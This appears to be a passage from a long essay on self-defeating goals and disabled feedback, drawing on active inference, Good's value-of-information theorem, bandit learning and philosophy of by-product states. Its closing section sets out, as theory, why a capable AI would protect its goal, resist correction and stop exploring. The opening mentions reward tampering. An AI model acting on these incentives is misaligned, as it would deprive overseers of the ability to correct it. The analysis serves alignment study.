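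A few examples are not enough to support that strong a conclusion, and Everitt and colleagues identify conditions under which an agent has no incentive to tamper. However, their analysis assumes that the channels for actions and observations are well defined and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Real agents may not satisfy them, so the diagrams are most useful for finding out which assumptions a particular design depends on.

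### Moving by discounting the evidence of stillness

According to a theory of the brain called active inference, people discount evidence every time they move. The theory holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error. It can do this by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by changing the input, which is action. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a rising arm, and reflexes in the spinal cord move the arm until the prediction comes true.

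According to *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013), the brain has to discount evidence from the senses in order to move the arm. Before the movement starts, that evidence indicates that the arm is still. If the brain relied on it, it would correct its prediction that the arm is moving, and the arm would stay where it was. The brain therefore has to reduce the precision it assigns to the evidence, meaning its confidence in it, which the paper calls sensory attenuation.

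A weighted average gives the basic idea. Let 1 stand for the predicted movement and 0 for the stillness that the senses report. If the brain gives these precisions p and s, its combined estimate is

p/(p + s)

The estimate is 0.5 when the precisions are equal, 0.9 when the prediction is nine times as precise as the senses, and 0.1 when the senses are nine times as precise as the prediction. In Brown and colleagues' more detailed simulations, movement was also about half its full size when the precisions were equal, and grew as attenuation increased. They suggest that this is why athletes can freeze under pressure when they pay too much attention to their movements.

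On this theory, the brain can start a movement only by giving less weight to the evidence about whether the body is moving. *Reframing the lived experience of persistent dizziness* gives the example of rapid eye movements, during which people don't see the scene sweep past. Unlike an agent with a delusion box, the brain makes its prediction of movement come true, and it stops discounting the evidence when the movement ends.

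### The force-matching illusion

The main evidence that Brown and colleagues try to explain comes from a task devised by Shergill and colleagues. A lever presses on a person's left index finger, and the person then tries to reproduce the force. When people press on the lever with their right index finger, they consistently press too hard, as if self-produced touch felt weaker. They are much more accurate when they use a slider or joystick to control a motor that presses for them. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2022), in *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena*, cite research that found this attenuation in 315 of 322 people.

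Brown and colleagues reproduced the illusion by assuming that people report the lower end of the range of forces they consider likely. Suppose someone estimates an outside force at 2 newtons, give or take 0.3, and so reports 1.7. If attenuation widens the margin to 0.8 for a force they produce themselves, 2 newtons feels like only 1.2, and they have to press with 2.5 newtons to feel the same 1.7.

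People with schizophrenia are less prone to the illusion, so they perform the task more accurately. When Brown and colleagues removed attenuation from their simulation, they had to make the predictions more precise to restore movement. The simulated person then judged the forces accurately but wrongly inferred that something outside was pushing back. Brown and colleagues compare this error to the delusion that someone else controls one's actions. The comparison is speculative, but it suggests why trusting the senses fully might not improve a person's beliefs.

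A rival account explains the illusion without saying that people must discount evidence to move. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of the command to predict the resulting touch, then reduces the sensation accordingly. Engineers call the predictor a forward model. A slider breaks the usual link between moving one finger and feeling pressure on another, so the brain can't predict the touch and the sensation keeps its full strength.

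Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) worked this account out in detail in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability in self-touch*. They reasoned that errors in the brain's predictions should make people's responses more variable when they press directly. New and existing data confirmed this, even after allowing for the larger average force. The data also indicated that the brain divides the sensation by some factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount, which suggests that it predicts how strong the touch will be, not just that it will happen.

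Brown and colleagues object that a forward model can't explain why people become less sensitive to external touches while moving, and up to 400 milliseconds before they start. Kilteni and Ehrsson reply that this is a separate phenomenon, called gating. They had 24 people compare pairs of taps on the left index finger. A tap that people triggered with their right hand felt about 0.25 newtons weaker than an identical tap triggered by a machine, but people judged its strength just as precisely. When the left arm was moving, people judged both kinds of tap less precisely, but the taps felt only slightly weaker. The two effects were not correlated.

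This is a serious problem for Brown and colleagues' explanation of the illusion, which is that a self-made touch feels weaker because the brain treats it as less precise. It is less of a problem for their claim about movement, since touch did become less precise in the finger that felt the taps when its own arm moved. But Kilteni and Ehrsson attribute that loss to the extra sensations from a moving limb, which would make touch less precise even if the brain had no need to discount anything.

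Other researchers have questioned whether action weakens touch at all. Job and Kilteni (2023) defend attenuation in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, responding to experiments in which touch seemed to feel stronger. *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets* proposes a different mechanism, in which the brain infers whether it caused a sensation.

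Whether attenuation counts as self-disabled feedback depends on which theory is right. If Brown and colleagues are right, the brain must give up some information about its body in order to move. If the forward-model account is right, the brain mainly removes what it could already predict, which may make unexpected touches easier to notice.

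## What an agent can repair without changing its goal

Many agents that lose their feedback could recover it without changing their goal. A learner that avoids an option after one bad draw could try it again, and a controller could add small probes to its actions. Whether they should depends on what the information is worth to them. The usual starting point for that question is a theorem the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

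### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957 about someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second probability if each is correct relative to its evidence. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

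Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds much the same argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved a similar result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note first published in 1990.

The proof is short. An agent that doesn't look picks the act with the highest expected utility. Call this act a\*. Now suppose the agent can first make a free observation, and write e for each possible result. The expected utility of a\* is an average over these results:

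EU(a\*) = Σ P(e) EU(a\* | e)

After seeing e, the agent can still choose a\*, but it picks whichever act is best given e. That act is worth at least as much as a\* is, given e. Since this holds for every result, it also holds for the average:

Σ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ EU(a\*)

The two sides are equal only if a\* remains a best choice after every possible result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare looking to setting tax rates separately for each US state. The best separate rates raise total income at least as much as the best uniform rates, because the government could still choose the same rates everywhere.

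Gathering evidence improves choices only on average, and true evidence can still lead to a worse one. In an example from Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), staying indoors is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. If all three are equally likely, going out is worth 7 on average, so staying in is better. Someone who learns that it isn't raining will go out, because going out is now worth 10 on average. If it turns out to be windy, they get 6 instead of 8. Checking for rain before deciding is still worthwhile, because it raises the expected value from 8 to about 9.3.

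### When it is better not to look

Suppose a policy has a value of 10 if it works and −6 if it doesn't, with even odds, and stopping has a value of 0. An agent that must decide without knowing whether the policy works should run it, for an average value of 2. An agent that knew in advance would run it only if it worked, for an average of 5. Knowing is therefore worth 3. If finding out reduces the value by 4, the agent does better over a single round by not finding out, because finding out would leave it with an average of 1 instead of 2.

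Over ten rounds, looking can become the better choice. If the policy works either in every round or in none, the agent needs to look only once, and it can expect 50 − 4 = 46 by looking and 20 by staying blind. Looking is already better over two rounds, by 6 to 4. But if the policy's success is random and independent in each round, the agent has to look every round and loses 4 each time. It can then expect only 10 by looking, compared with 20 by staying blind, so it should stay blind.

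It can therefore be rational for an agent to go without feedback, depending on how much it gives up to check and how many later decisions checking would improve. Even a monitor that takes no resources to use can be worthless. Suppose such a monitor is right with probability q. When it indicates failure, the expected value of running the policy is 10(1 − q) − 6q, which is negative only if q is above 0.625. A monitor that is right 60% of the time carries some information, but it would never change the agent's decision. One that is right 80% of the time raises the expected value of a round from 2 to 3.4.

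How much the agent values knowing whether its policy works also depends on its confidence. If it is 90% sure that the policy works, it will value knowing at only 0.6 per round, and if it is certain, it will value knowing at zero. An overconfident agent may therefore skip an easy check that would have exposed its overconfidence.

### Plans that count information

An agent often finds out whether a policy works by running it, unless it runs the policy in a way that hides the result. Suppose there are two ways to run the same policy, and either both work or neither does. The open way yields 10 if it works and −6 if it doesn't, and the agent sees the result. The hidden way yields 11 or −5, but the agent sees no results until all ten rounds are over.

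| Plan for ten rounds | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Hidden way every time | 30 |
| Open way, stopping if it fails | 47 |
| Open way once, then the hidden way if it worked | 51.5 |

A planner that considers only the next round always chooses the hidden way, because it yields 3 instead of 2. The best plan is to accept 1 less in the first round to find out whether to continue, then give up feedback once it is no longer useful. Doctors do something similar when they take blood cultures before the first dose of antibiotics.

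The general theory of such plans uses the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent can't see the state of the world, but after each action it makes an observation whose probability depends on the action and the new state. It tracks its belief state, the probability it gives to each possible state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. Only the third square, the goal, looks different from the others. At first, the robot thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the other three. Each attempt to move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west. After two attempts without seeing the goal, it is about 74% sure that it is in the easternmost square.

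An ideal plan specifies an action for every belief state and accounts for how that action will affect later beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that such a plan does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to learn about it, because most actions do both. Stopping to ask the way also delays a robot, and crashing into a wall also reveals a dead end. An ideal planner also counts the loss if an action makes later observations less informative, which is why it starts with the open way in the example above.

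Much of the trouble in learning and control therefore comes from agents that plan only for the short term or treat their estimates as certain. A simple case is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. A greedy learner always plays the machine with the better average so far. Suppose it tries each machine once, and the better machine pays 0 while the worse one pays 1. The better machine's average stays at 0 and the other's stays above 0, so the learner never plays the better machine again. If the machines pay out 80% and 50% of the time, this happens to one learner in ten. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes research in which similar failures remained fairly likely after many initial samples, even for learners that updated by Bayes' rule.

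*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that a greedy learner can fail when there is a decoy, a false model that recommends the wrong option but correctly predicts that option's reward. The controller that settled on a = b = 1 had found a decoy, since its predictions were correct at the gain it used. If no decoy exists, ordinary results eventually expose a bad option and the greedy learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero, so a myopic agent doesn't need probes.

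### Why ideal plans are hard to compute

An agent that always sees the current state can ignore the past, which makes the best plan fairly easy to compute. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with a partly hidden state is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve every problem in this class.

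*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) explains two obstacles to planning. First, the best action may depend on everything the agent has done and observed. With two actions and two observations, the number of possible histories quadruples at every step and passes a trillion after 20 steps. Second, the agent can replace its history with a belief state, but the number of belief states it would have to consider grows exponentially with the number of states of the world.

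Informative sensors make planning easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) gives a method for finding nearly optimal plans when every observation is at least somewhat informative. The method's running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Dobson and colleagues need only a weaker condition, that a guess based on the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. Being 99% sure that at least one guess was right takes seven guesses if ρ is 0.5 and 44 if ρ is 0.1. The agent doesn't know which guess was right, but it can plan using a record of recent steps and the probabilities of when it last guessed right.

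The proven limit on the running time grows exponentially with 1/ρ, so a worse monitor can also make a good plan harder to find. The model assumes that the agent's actions don't affect how informative its observations are, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that can blind its own monitor. In practice, most agents have to use shortcuts, as adaptive controllers do.

### Where the theorem does not apply

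Good's proof assumes that gathering information changes only what the agent believes. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography until a plot summary reveals the villain. The reader still has the same two books to choose from, but one is now less enjoyable. Checking whether you are asleep breaks the same assumption, and so does bouncing light off a levitated bead to find its position.

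The theorem also assumes that the agent loses nothing by gathering the evidence. But a controller's probes worsen its performance, a patient who drops a precaution has to face the feared situation without it, and a hospital's holdout group goes without the benefits of a risk score. These cases fall outside the theorem, so each agent has to weigh the loss against the value of the evidence, as in the ten-round example.

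Free evidence can also do harm if others predict or respond to the agent's looking. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails in games where an act changes the probabilities of the states it depends on. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example with a reliable predictor and two boxes. If the predictor expected the agent to look out of the window, it put $1 in the black box. Otherwise, it put $2 in the white box. An agent that thinks both predictions equally likely and doesn't look will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor expected this and takes the black box, which is worth 50 cents on average by the probabilities it held before looking.

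The example is artificial and assumes that the agent ignores what its choice indicates about a prediction already made. A more practical version of the problem arises in share trading, where traders set prices based on what they expect a regulator to do. In Bond and Goldstein's model, a government can therefore gain by committing to rely less on prices.

Finally, the agent has to be certain that it will respond properly to what it learns. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth describes Ann, who can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. She can make a small bet to win or lose $1, make a large bet to win $2 or lose $10, or not bet. Without more information, she can't expect to gain by betting. If she sees the first toss, she should be two-thirds sure that the second will match it. Betting on a match then gains her 33 cents on average with the small bet and loses her $2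 with the large one.

But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that she will overreact, become almost sure of a match and take the large bet. (Neth has her become 90% sure, but the two bets would then look equally good to her, so she has to be slightly surer than that.) Looking is worth

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

This is negative if ε is greater than 1/7, so Ann may rationally refuse free information even if she would have responded to it correctly.

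The hospital that kept retraining its risk score would have done better to ignore the new data. A controller with a fixed, high gain and a noisy sensor has the same problem, because it responds to every reading. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a related result for cautious agents that judge each policy by its worst expected value over a range of probabilities. Free information can harm such an agent only if the agent has to act on it.

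### Looking later

An agent that is likely to overreact can look less often. Neth uses this to explain the common advice not to check a share portfolio every day. Suppose a portfolio gains 7% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%. It will fall on about 49% of trading days but in only about 32% of years. An owner who checks once a year sees far fewer chance losses, and so has fewer occasions to sell because of them.

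Delay also helps when looking disturbs the state, as it does with sleep, but it lets mistakes last longer. In the ten-round example, a look that doesn't itself reduce the payoff gives a total of 50 if it comes at the start. If it comes after three rounds, the agent has to act without that information until then, and the total falls to 3 × 2 + 7 × 5 = 41.

### Letting something else look

An agent can also act on a fact without learning it. Ahmed and Salow argue that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever doing so has no downside, and that looking for the answer is only one way to do this. Someone who keeps waking to check the time can set an alarm clock, which makes getting up depend on the time without any checking. Similarly, in blind grading, a university office matches marks to names so that the grader, who might give too much weight to a student's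 earlier marks, doesn't see the names.

Ahmed and Salow's example is an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. A person who glances at it can tell the position only to within one place. If the hand points to position 53, the glance narrows it to 52, 53 or 54, so an even number looks twice as likely as an odd one. The same happens at every position, so a glance always makes the wrong answer look more likely. Someone offered bets on odd and even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1, should refuse both if they haven't looked, but after a glance they will buy the one that loses.

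Whether evidence can work like this is disputed, since a person who knew about the problem might seem able to correct for it. Ahmed and Salow reply that after a glance the person doesn't know exactly what evidence they have received. But a computer that could read the hand exactly would place the winning bet, and the person wouldn't need to look.

An agent that delegates a choice is safest delegating it to a machine with a fixed rule. Neth notes that Good's argument doesn't work for deciding whether someone else should learn more before choosing, a limit Good discussed in 1974. Another person may have different aims, or may draw conclusions from the evidence that the agent would reject.

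### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it restores | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Variation that links actions to their results | Worse performance while probing | No available sensor responds to what the agent needs to know |
| Independent sensor | A reading that the controller isn't pushing towards the target | A second instrument, with its own errors | The agent's actions distort both sensors |
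| Delayed monitoring | A state undisturbed by checking, and fewer reactions to chance | Mistakes last longer | The first mistake is fatal |
| Delegated monitoring | A response to the facts without the agent having to look | Setting up the delegate, and some loss of control | The delegate has other aims or misreads the evidence |
| Holdout group | Data on what happens without the intervention | Those held out lose its benefits | The group is too small, or the intervention affects it too |

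Different failures need different repairs. A second oximeter wouldn't help nurses who are giving a patient oxygen, because the oxygen would keep both readings up. They need a sensor that measures breathing more directly. An insomniac's problem is too much checking, so a probe can't help, but a recording might.

A hospital that is unsure how many patients to hold out should generally choose the larger number. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find that the total cost rises at most in proportion to the excess if the group is too large, but can rise faster if it is too small.

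All these repairs assume that the agent would use accurate information to pursue its goal. An agent that values only its own observations would not, and improving its planning will only make it better at finding and using a delusion box.

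## Changing the goal itself

Better planning doesn't help when pursuing a goal is what prevents someone from reaching it. Someone trying to fall asleep could plan the night perfectly, and the trying would still keep them awake. They have to aim at something else. But they would be choosing the new goal for the sake of the old one, and it is not obvious that anyone can do that and still stop pursuing the old one.

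### Three ways a goal can defeat itself

In a 2016 paper in *Dialectica*, the philosophers Sven Ove Hansson, Karin Edvardsson Björnberg and John Cantwell divided self-defeating goals into three types. In the first, the goal is an obstacle to its own fulfilment, as when a guest who badly wants to seem relaxed at a party becomes tense. In the second, setting the goal makes it harder to achieve. A town might negotiate over its flood-protection standard for so long that a flood comes before construction starts. In the third, disclosing the goal makes it harder to achieve. If a government announces that it will protect a forest in two years' time, the owners have a reason to fell the trees now.

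Hansson and colleagues only tentatively explored how well each remedy works against each type. Secrecy might save the forest, but it won't help the guest relax, because the guest already knows the goal. The town could copy its neighbour's standard, but that wouldn't help the government. Even where secrecy helps, outsiders can sometimes work out a goal from what an agent does, as Rowe and Yetman did with the Bank of Canada's inflation targets, and an organisation can't coordinate its staff around a goal they don't know.

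Some goals that disable their own feedback fit none of the three types. For example, the regulator may have achieved exactly what it wanted when the pollutant falls below the range its instruments can measure.

### Reasons to revise a goal

Goals have to be fairly stable to be useful. People save, train and make agreements to reach their goals, and they waste that effort if they change course whenever progress is slow. Edvardsson Björnberg argues that agents have a reason to reconsider a goal if they come to believe it is less achievable or less desirable than they thought. This reason isn't always sufficient, because there may be practical, moral or symbolic reasons to keep the goal.

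Evidence that a goal is self-defeating is mostly evidence about whether it can be achieved, but it is unusual because giving up the goal may bring it about. Someone who gives up on falling asleep may fall asleep, whereas a climber who gives up on a mountain because it is too steep does not reach the summit.

In 1997, the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries in road traffic. Critics have called it self-defeating. Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that a country could spend so much on this goal that it had too little left for preventing other deaths, and that total mortality could rise. Robert Long, writing in 2012 about similar goals in mining and construction, argued that unreachable goals make workers cynical and reduce their effort.

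Neither argument is strong. Elvik relied on the fact that richer people tend to live longer, which doesn't establish how many deaths a given expense causes. Psychologists have found that harder goals usually increase effort, up to the point where people give up, but it is unclear whether Vision Zero is past that point. Sweden had 223 road deaths in 2019, close to its interim target of 220 for 2020. Safer cars would probably have saved lives under any policy, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a goal that strongly defeats itself.

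Edvardsson and Hansson point out that some goals help mainly by guiding action and others mainly by motivating it. The interim target of 220 deaths guides action by giving planners a number to plan for. Zero may be out of reach, but it can still motivate people, because the country can keep getting closer to it and few people would want to name a number of deaths that is good enough.

An agent that can't verify its goal shouldn't always swap it for one it can verify, because being unable to tell two outcomes apart is no reason to value them equally. The philosopher Charles Peirce argued for such a swap in inquiry. He thought people should aim simply at settled belief, since they can't tell their true beliefs from their other beliefs. The general principle is that if an agent can't tell whether it has achieved a demanding goal or only a weaker one, the weaker goal is more rational. Olsson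 (2014), in *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology*, denies that this holds in general. The robot that could tape a photograph over its camera illustrates the problem. If it can't distinguish a clean floor from one that merely looks clean, the principle implies that it should aim for a floor that looks clean.

### A band instead of an exact value

The mildest change is to replace an exact target with a range of acceptable values. This can make a goal verifiable. If a thermometer can be wrong by up to half a degree, no reading can confirm that a room is at exactly 20°C. If the goal is to keep the room between 19°C and 21°C, any reading from 19.5°C to 20.5°C confirms it. In general, with a sensor error of at most ε and a band that extends b either side of the target, a reading y confirms success if

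|y − target| ≤ b − ε

No reading can do so if the band is narrower than the sensor's error.

A band also lets the controller probe the system. Suppose that one unit of heating changes a room's temperature by an unknown amount between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees. The temperature would otherwise differ from its target by a random error of up to 0.5 degrees, and anything within 2 degrees of the target is acceptable. The controller can then push the temperature up or down by one unit at every step without leaving the band. After 25 pushes, its estimate of the effect will typically be off by about 0.06 degrees. If the goal were instead to minimise the total squared deviation from an exact target, and the true effect were 1 degree, the same pushes would add 25 to that total.

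This works only if deviations within the band are harmless. A physicist who wants a bead as still as possible has no such band, and neither does a road agency trying to prevent deaths. A controller that does nothing inside the band may also let the temperature settle near the edge, where a small disturbance is enough to push it out.

### A substitute target

An agent can instead aim at a different quantity. Vision Zero did this by replacing the traditional focus on accidents with a focus on deaths and serious injuries. Drivers go more slowly at roundabouts than at junctions with traffic lights, and fewer people die. But roundabouts tend to have more crashes, so an agency that aimed to reduce crashes would keep the lights.

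The new target is closer to what people care about, but it gives less feedback because deaths are rarer than crashes. The psychologist James Reason wrote in 2000 that an organisation's accident rate usually falls quickly at first and then levels off, after which it is a poor guide to how well the organisation would cope with the next hazard.

Suppose one factory averages two serious accidents a year and another averages one, with accidents occurring independently. The chance of an accident-free year is 14% in the first and 37% in the second, so such a year is 2.7 times as likely in the safer factory. If both accident rates fall to a tenth of those levels, the chances become 82% and 90%, and the ratio falls to 1.1. The first factory is still twice as dangerous, but an accident-free year is now almost no evidence of which factory is safer.

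Counting near misses could restore the signal. If there are 100 near misses for every accident, these two factories average 20 and 10 a year. The more dangerous one will have at least 15 in about 90% of years, and the safer one in about 8%.

A substitute goal works only if it stays linked to the original goal once people start pursuing it. If managers reward departments for having few near misses, staff may stop reporting them. Sidney Dekker complained in 2017 that rewards for low accident figures encourage people to commit fraud and suppress bad news. Near misses are easier to hide than accidents, so a factory may do best to study them without setting a target for them. Central banks would need similar caution if they replaced inflation with nominal GDP as their target.

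### Getting something by aiming at something else

The most radical redesign is to stop aiming at the desired state, or at any measure of it, and let it come about as a by-product. Henry Sidgwick gave the classic argument for this in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). His paradox of hedonism is that the desire for pleasure defeats itself when it is too dominant, because many of the best pleasures depend on wanting something else. A chess player who doesn't care about winning gets little excitement from the game. Someone who reads history only for enjoyment never becomes absorbed in finding out what happened.

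This differs from the harm that monitoring did in some of the happiness experiments, because a person who wanted only pleasure would miss these pleasures even if they never checked how they felt.

Sidgwick didn't conclude that pleasure is a bad goal. He thought people could generally choose an activity for pleasure and then want something else while doing it. The chess player can decide to play because chess is fun, and then spend the next two hours wanting to win.

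Elster (1981), in *States that are essentially by-products*, is more pessimistic. He argues that some states can come about only through actions people take for other ends, so nobody can bring them about "intelligently and intentionally". Examples include a writer who wants posterity to admire a diary for its unrivalled sincerity and a donor who wants to be famous for giving anonymously. The New Inquiry describes a third example from Elster, spontaneity, which people can recognise only after the fact.

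The chapter *States that are essentially by-products*, in Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, identifies two mistakes about states that arise only as by-products of pursuing something else. The moral fallacy is to try to produce such a state because it is desirable. The intellectual fallacy is to assume that someone in such a state planned it, when its presence suggests that they didn't. For example, anyone who asks a spontaneous person for their method commits the intellectual fallacy, and is likely to commit the moral fallacy next by trying to be spontaneous.

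The chapter also considers the objection that people might be able to produce these states indirectly. Blaise Pascal advised people who couldn't decide to believe in God to behave as believers do, and expected belief to follow. Such a plan may work, but a person who remembers adopting a belief for its benefits has a reason to doubt it. The plan therefore works best if they forget that it was a plan, but then they can't notice if it goes wrong.

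How far Elster is right depends on why the direct attempt fails. Fame for anonymous giving is a contradiction, so no technique could produce it. Wanting to sleep makes people tense but doesn't rule out sleep. A pill can still work for someone who badly wants to sleep, and paradoxical intention gives the patient something else to try. Sincerity is somewhere in between. Nobody can write sincerely to win admiration for sincerity, but the would-be diarist could start a diary that no one else will read and become sincere by habit. An indirect plan is therefore worth trying when the motive merely interferes with the state, but hopeless when the state excludes the motive by definition.

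Even a good indirect plan gives little control. The chess player can choose a stronger opponent, but can't directly adjust how much pleasure the game brings.

### Keeping a standard without consulting it

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes the same problem in theories. It calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well than they otherwise would. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be good. She works so hard that she is often exhausted and sometimes depressed. If she cared most about her own happiness, she would work less, but she would find the work boring and be less happy overall. So she is better off with her devotion to writing, even though it regularly leads her to act against her own interests.

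Parfit argued that this does not refute the self-interest theory, under which each person's aim is for their own life to go as well as possible. The theory supports whatever motives serve that aim, and for Kate those include caring more about something else. Her case would refute the theory only if the theory also required people to always act out of self-interest, which it doesn't.

A theory is self-effacing if its aims are best served when people stop believing it. Kate needn't stop believing the self-interest theory, since she can believe it and still love her work. But if the belief spoilt her devotion to her work by making her suspicious of it, she would do better to believe something else, and the theory would imply that she should get rid of her belief in it. Parfit didn't regard this as a refutation either, because a theory can be true even if it is bad for people to believe it.

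As long as Kate still believes the theory, she can notice that writing has begun to ruin her life and conclude that something must change. If she had lost the belief, she might notice the same facts but not see them as a reason to stop.

Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes a "sophisticated consequentialist", who accepts that the right actions are those with the best consequences but doesn't normally think about consequences when acting. Railton's example is Juan, who travels to see his wife because he loves her and she is unhappy, without asking whether the fare would do more good as a donation. But he would live differently if he came to see that living this way was incompatible with the standard he accepts. Like a sensor outside a control loop, the standard doesn't drive each action, but Juan can still use it to notice that something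 has gone wrong.

One objection is that love with such a condition isn't quite love. Railton replies that the condition applies to Juan's way of life, not to each visit. Juan may sometimes act wrongly by his own standard, because the character that leads him to do so is still the best one for him to have.

The more serious difficulty is practical. Even if Juan would change after seeing a conflict, he may never see one if he never consults a standard.

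### Who checks the new goal

An agent that has really dropped its old goal has no reason to check whether the new goal still serves the old one. John Stuart Mill observed that people who first want money for what it can buy may come to want it for its own sake. Someone who began saving to feel secure can end up living miserably despite having a fortune, while doing very well at saving money. But an agent that keeps checking against the old goal may bring back the interference that made it change goals.

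Occasional reviews are a compromise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new goal has a 2% chance each month of ceasing to serve the old one. After that, it loses 10 units of value a month until someone notices, and each review costs 5 units in disruption. If the agent reviews its goal every n months, the average monthly loss is roughly

5/n + 0.1n

This is smallest, at about 1.4, with a review every seven months. Monthly reviews would raise it to 5.1. With no reviews, the monthly loss would eventually approach 10.

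The agent has to commit to the reviews while it still cares about the old goal, because later it may see no point in them. It can also leave the checking to someone else. A sleep clinic, for example, can track whether a patient sleeps while the patient attends to other things. Sidgwick considered a political version, in which a few people would judge rules by their effect on general happiness and everyone else would just follow them. Someone would still be checking the results, but nobody could hold the few to account, because the arrangement works only if the others don't know about it. The sleep patient, by contrast, has agreed to the monitoring and can ask to see the results.

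### Whether self-defeat refutes a theory

Kate's problem comes from trying to follow a theory. A theory's aims can also be defeated when people follow it perfectly, which Parfit called direct self-defeat. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that even direct self-defeat is no reason to reject a theory.

The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Andy and Betty have robbed a bank, and the police hold them in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves seven. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing. So if both follow the self-interest theory, each serves seven years instead of one.

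A person and their future self can be in the same position. Fullhart describes a left-wing nobleman of 20 who knows he will be right-wing by 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. If he acts on his preferences at each age, he makes both gifts and they cancel out, though at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

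The first objection to such theories is that they are inconsistent, because they imply that Andy should confess and that Betty should confess, but that they shouldn't both confess. Fullhart replies that these judgements compare different options. We take Betty's choice as given when we ask what Andy should do (the Act Perspective), but not when we ask what the pair should do (the Pattern Perspective).

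The second charge is that a theory with two verdicts can't guide action. Fullhart answers that only the Act Perspective is meant to guide action, because the Pattern Perspective ignores what the agent knows about choices made elsewhere. In one example, parents promise a teenager a car for completing 1,000 chores, and nothing for completing 999. The teenager would rather do all the chores and get the car than do none, but will probably miss one, and so should go to the lake instead. Even someone with a 99.9% chance of doing each chore has only a 37% chance of finishing them all.

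This is convincing about Andy, who can't control Betty, but it is harder to accept when the other choices are the agent's own. Fullhart also discusses Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to comment on a student's paper but knows that he would accept the task and then not do it. From the Act Perspective he should decline, even though he is able to accept and write the comments, so his own predictable failure becomes part of his excuse.

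If direct self-defeat were enough to refute a theory, it might refute many theories. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, argues that morality, like self-interest, is sometimes directly self-defeating.

Fullhart doesn't extend the argument to indirect self-defeat, which comes in several kinds that may need different answers. The usual response to such self-defeat, which Railton also gives, is to separate the standard that makes an action right from the procedure for choosing actions. This response works less well for goals, because the main purpose of a goal is to guide action, whereas a theory can be correct even if nobody should use it to make decisions. If a goal defeats itself, the thing it aims at may still be worth having, but the agent has a good reason to stop using that goal to get it.

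### Why a rational agent protects its goal

At 20, the nobleman has a reason to prevent his own change of heart. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that almost any sufficiently capable AI would have the same reason. For example, if an agent that loves books lets someone change it into one that burns them, it will act against its original goal for the rest of its existence.

Everitt and colleagues worked this out formally in their 2016 paper on self-modification. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Say that it now wins 60% of its games and would win none after the change, because it would no longer have any reason to play well. What it does depends on how it evaluates the change:

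| How the program evaluates its future | Value per game if it keeps its goal | Value per game it expects after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1 | It makes the change |
| By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 0.6 | 0.6 | It is indifferent and may make the change by accident |
| By its present goal, foreseeing how it will play | 0.6 | 0 | It refuses |

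The proof for the last kind of agent is short. Let V(π) be the future value, by the agent's present goal, if it follows policy π from the next step on. The agent already has a policy π\* that maximises this value, so for any replacement π′,

V(π′) ≤ V(π\*)

No replacement can be an improvement, and the agent will accept only replacements that do equally well, such as a faster program that makes the same moves. Hibbard had proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues extended it to agents that break ties arbitrarily.

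Such an agent resists correction even if its goal is a mistake, like the agent that avoided its user and kept gathering rocks. If its designers meant it to refine its goal as it learned more, it will have an incentive to stop that learning. Everitt and colleagues add that it may also remove its own tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility according to its current beliefs. An agent that is confident in a false model of the world could therefore stop the exploration that would have exposed the error.

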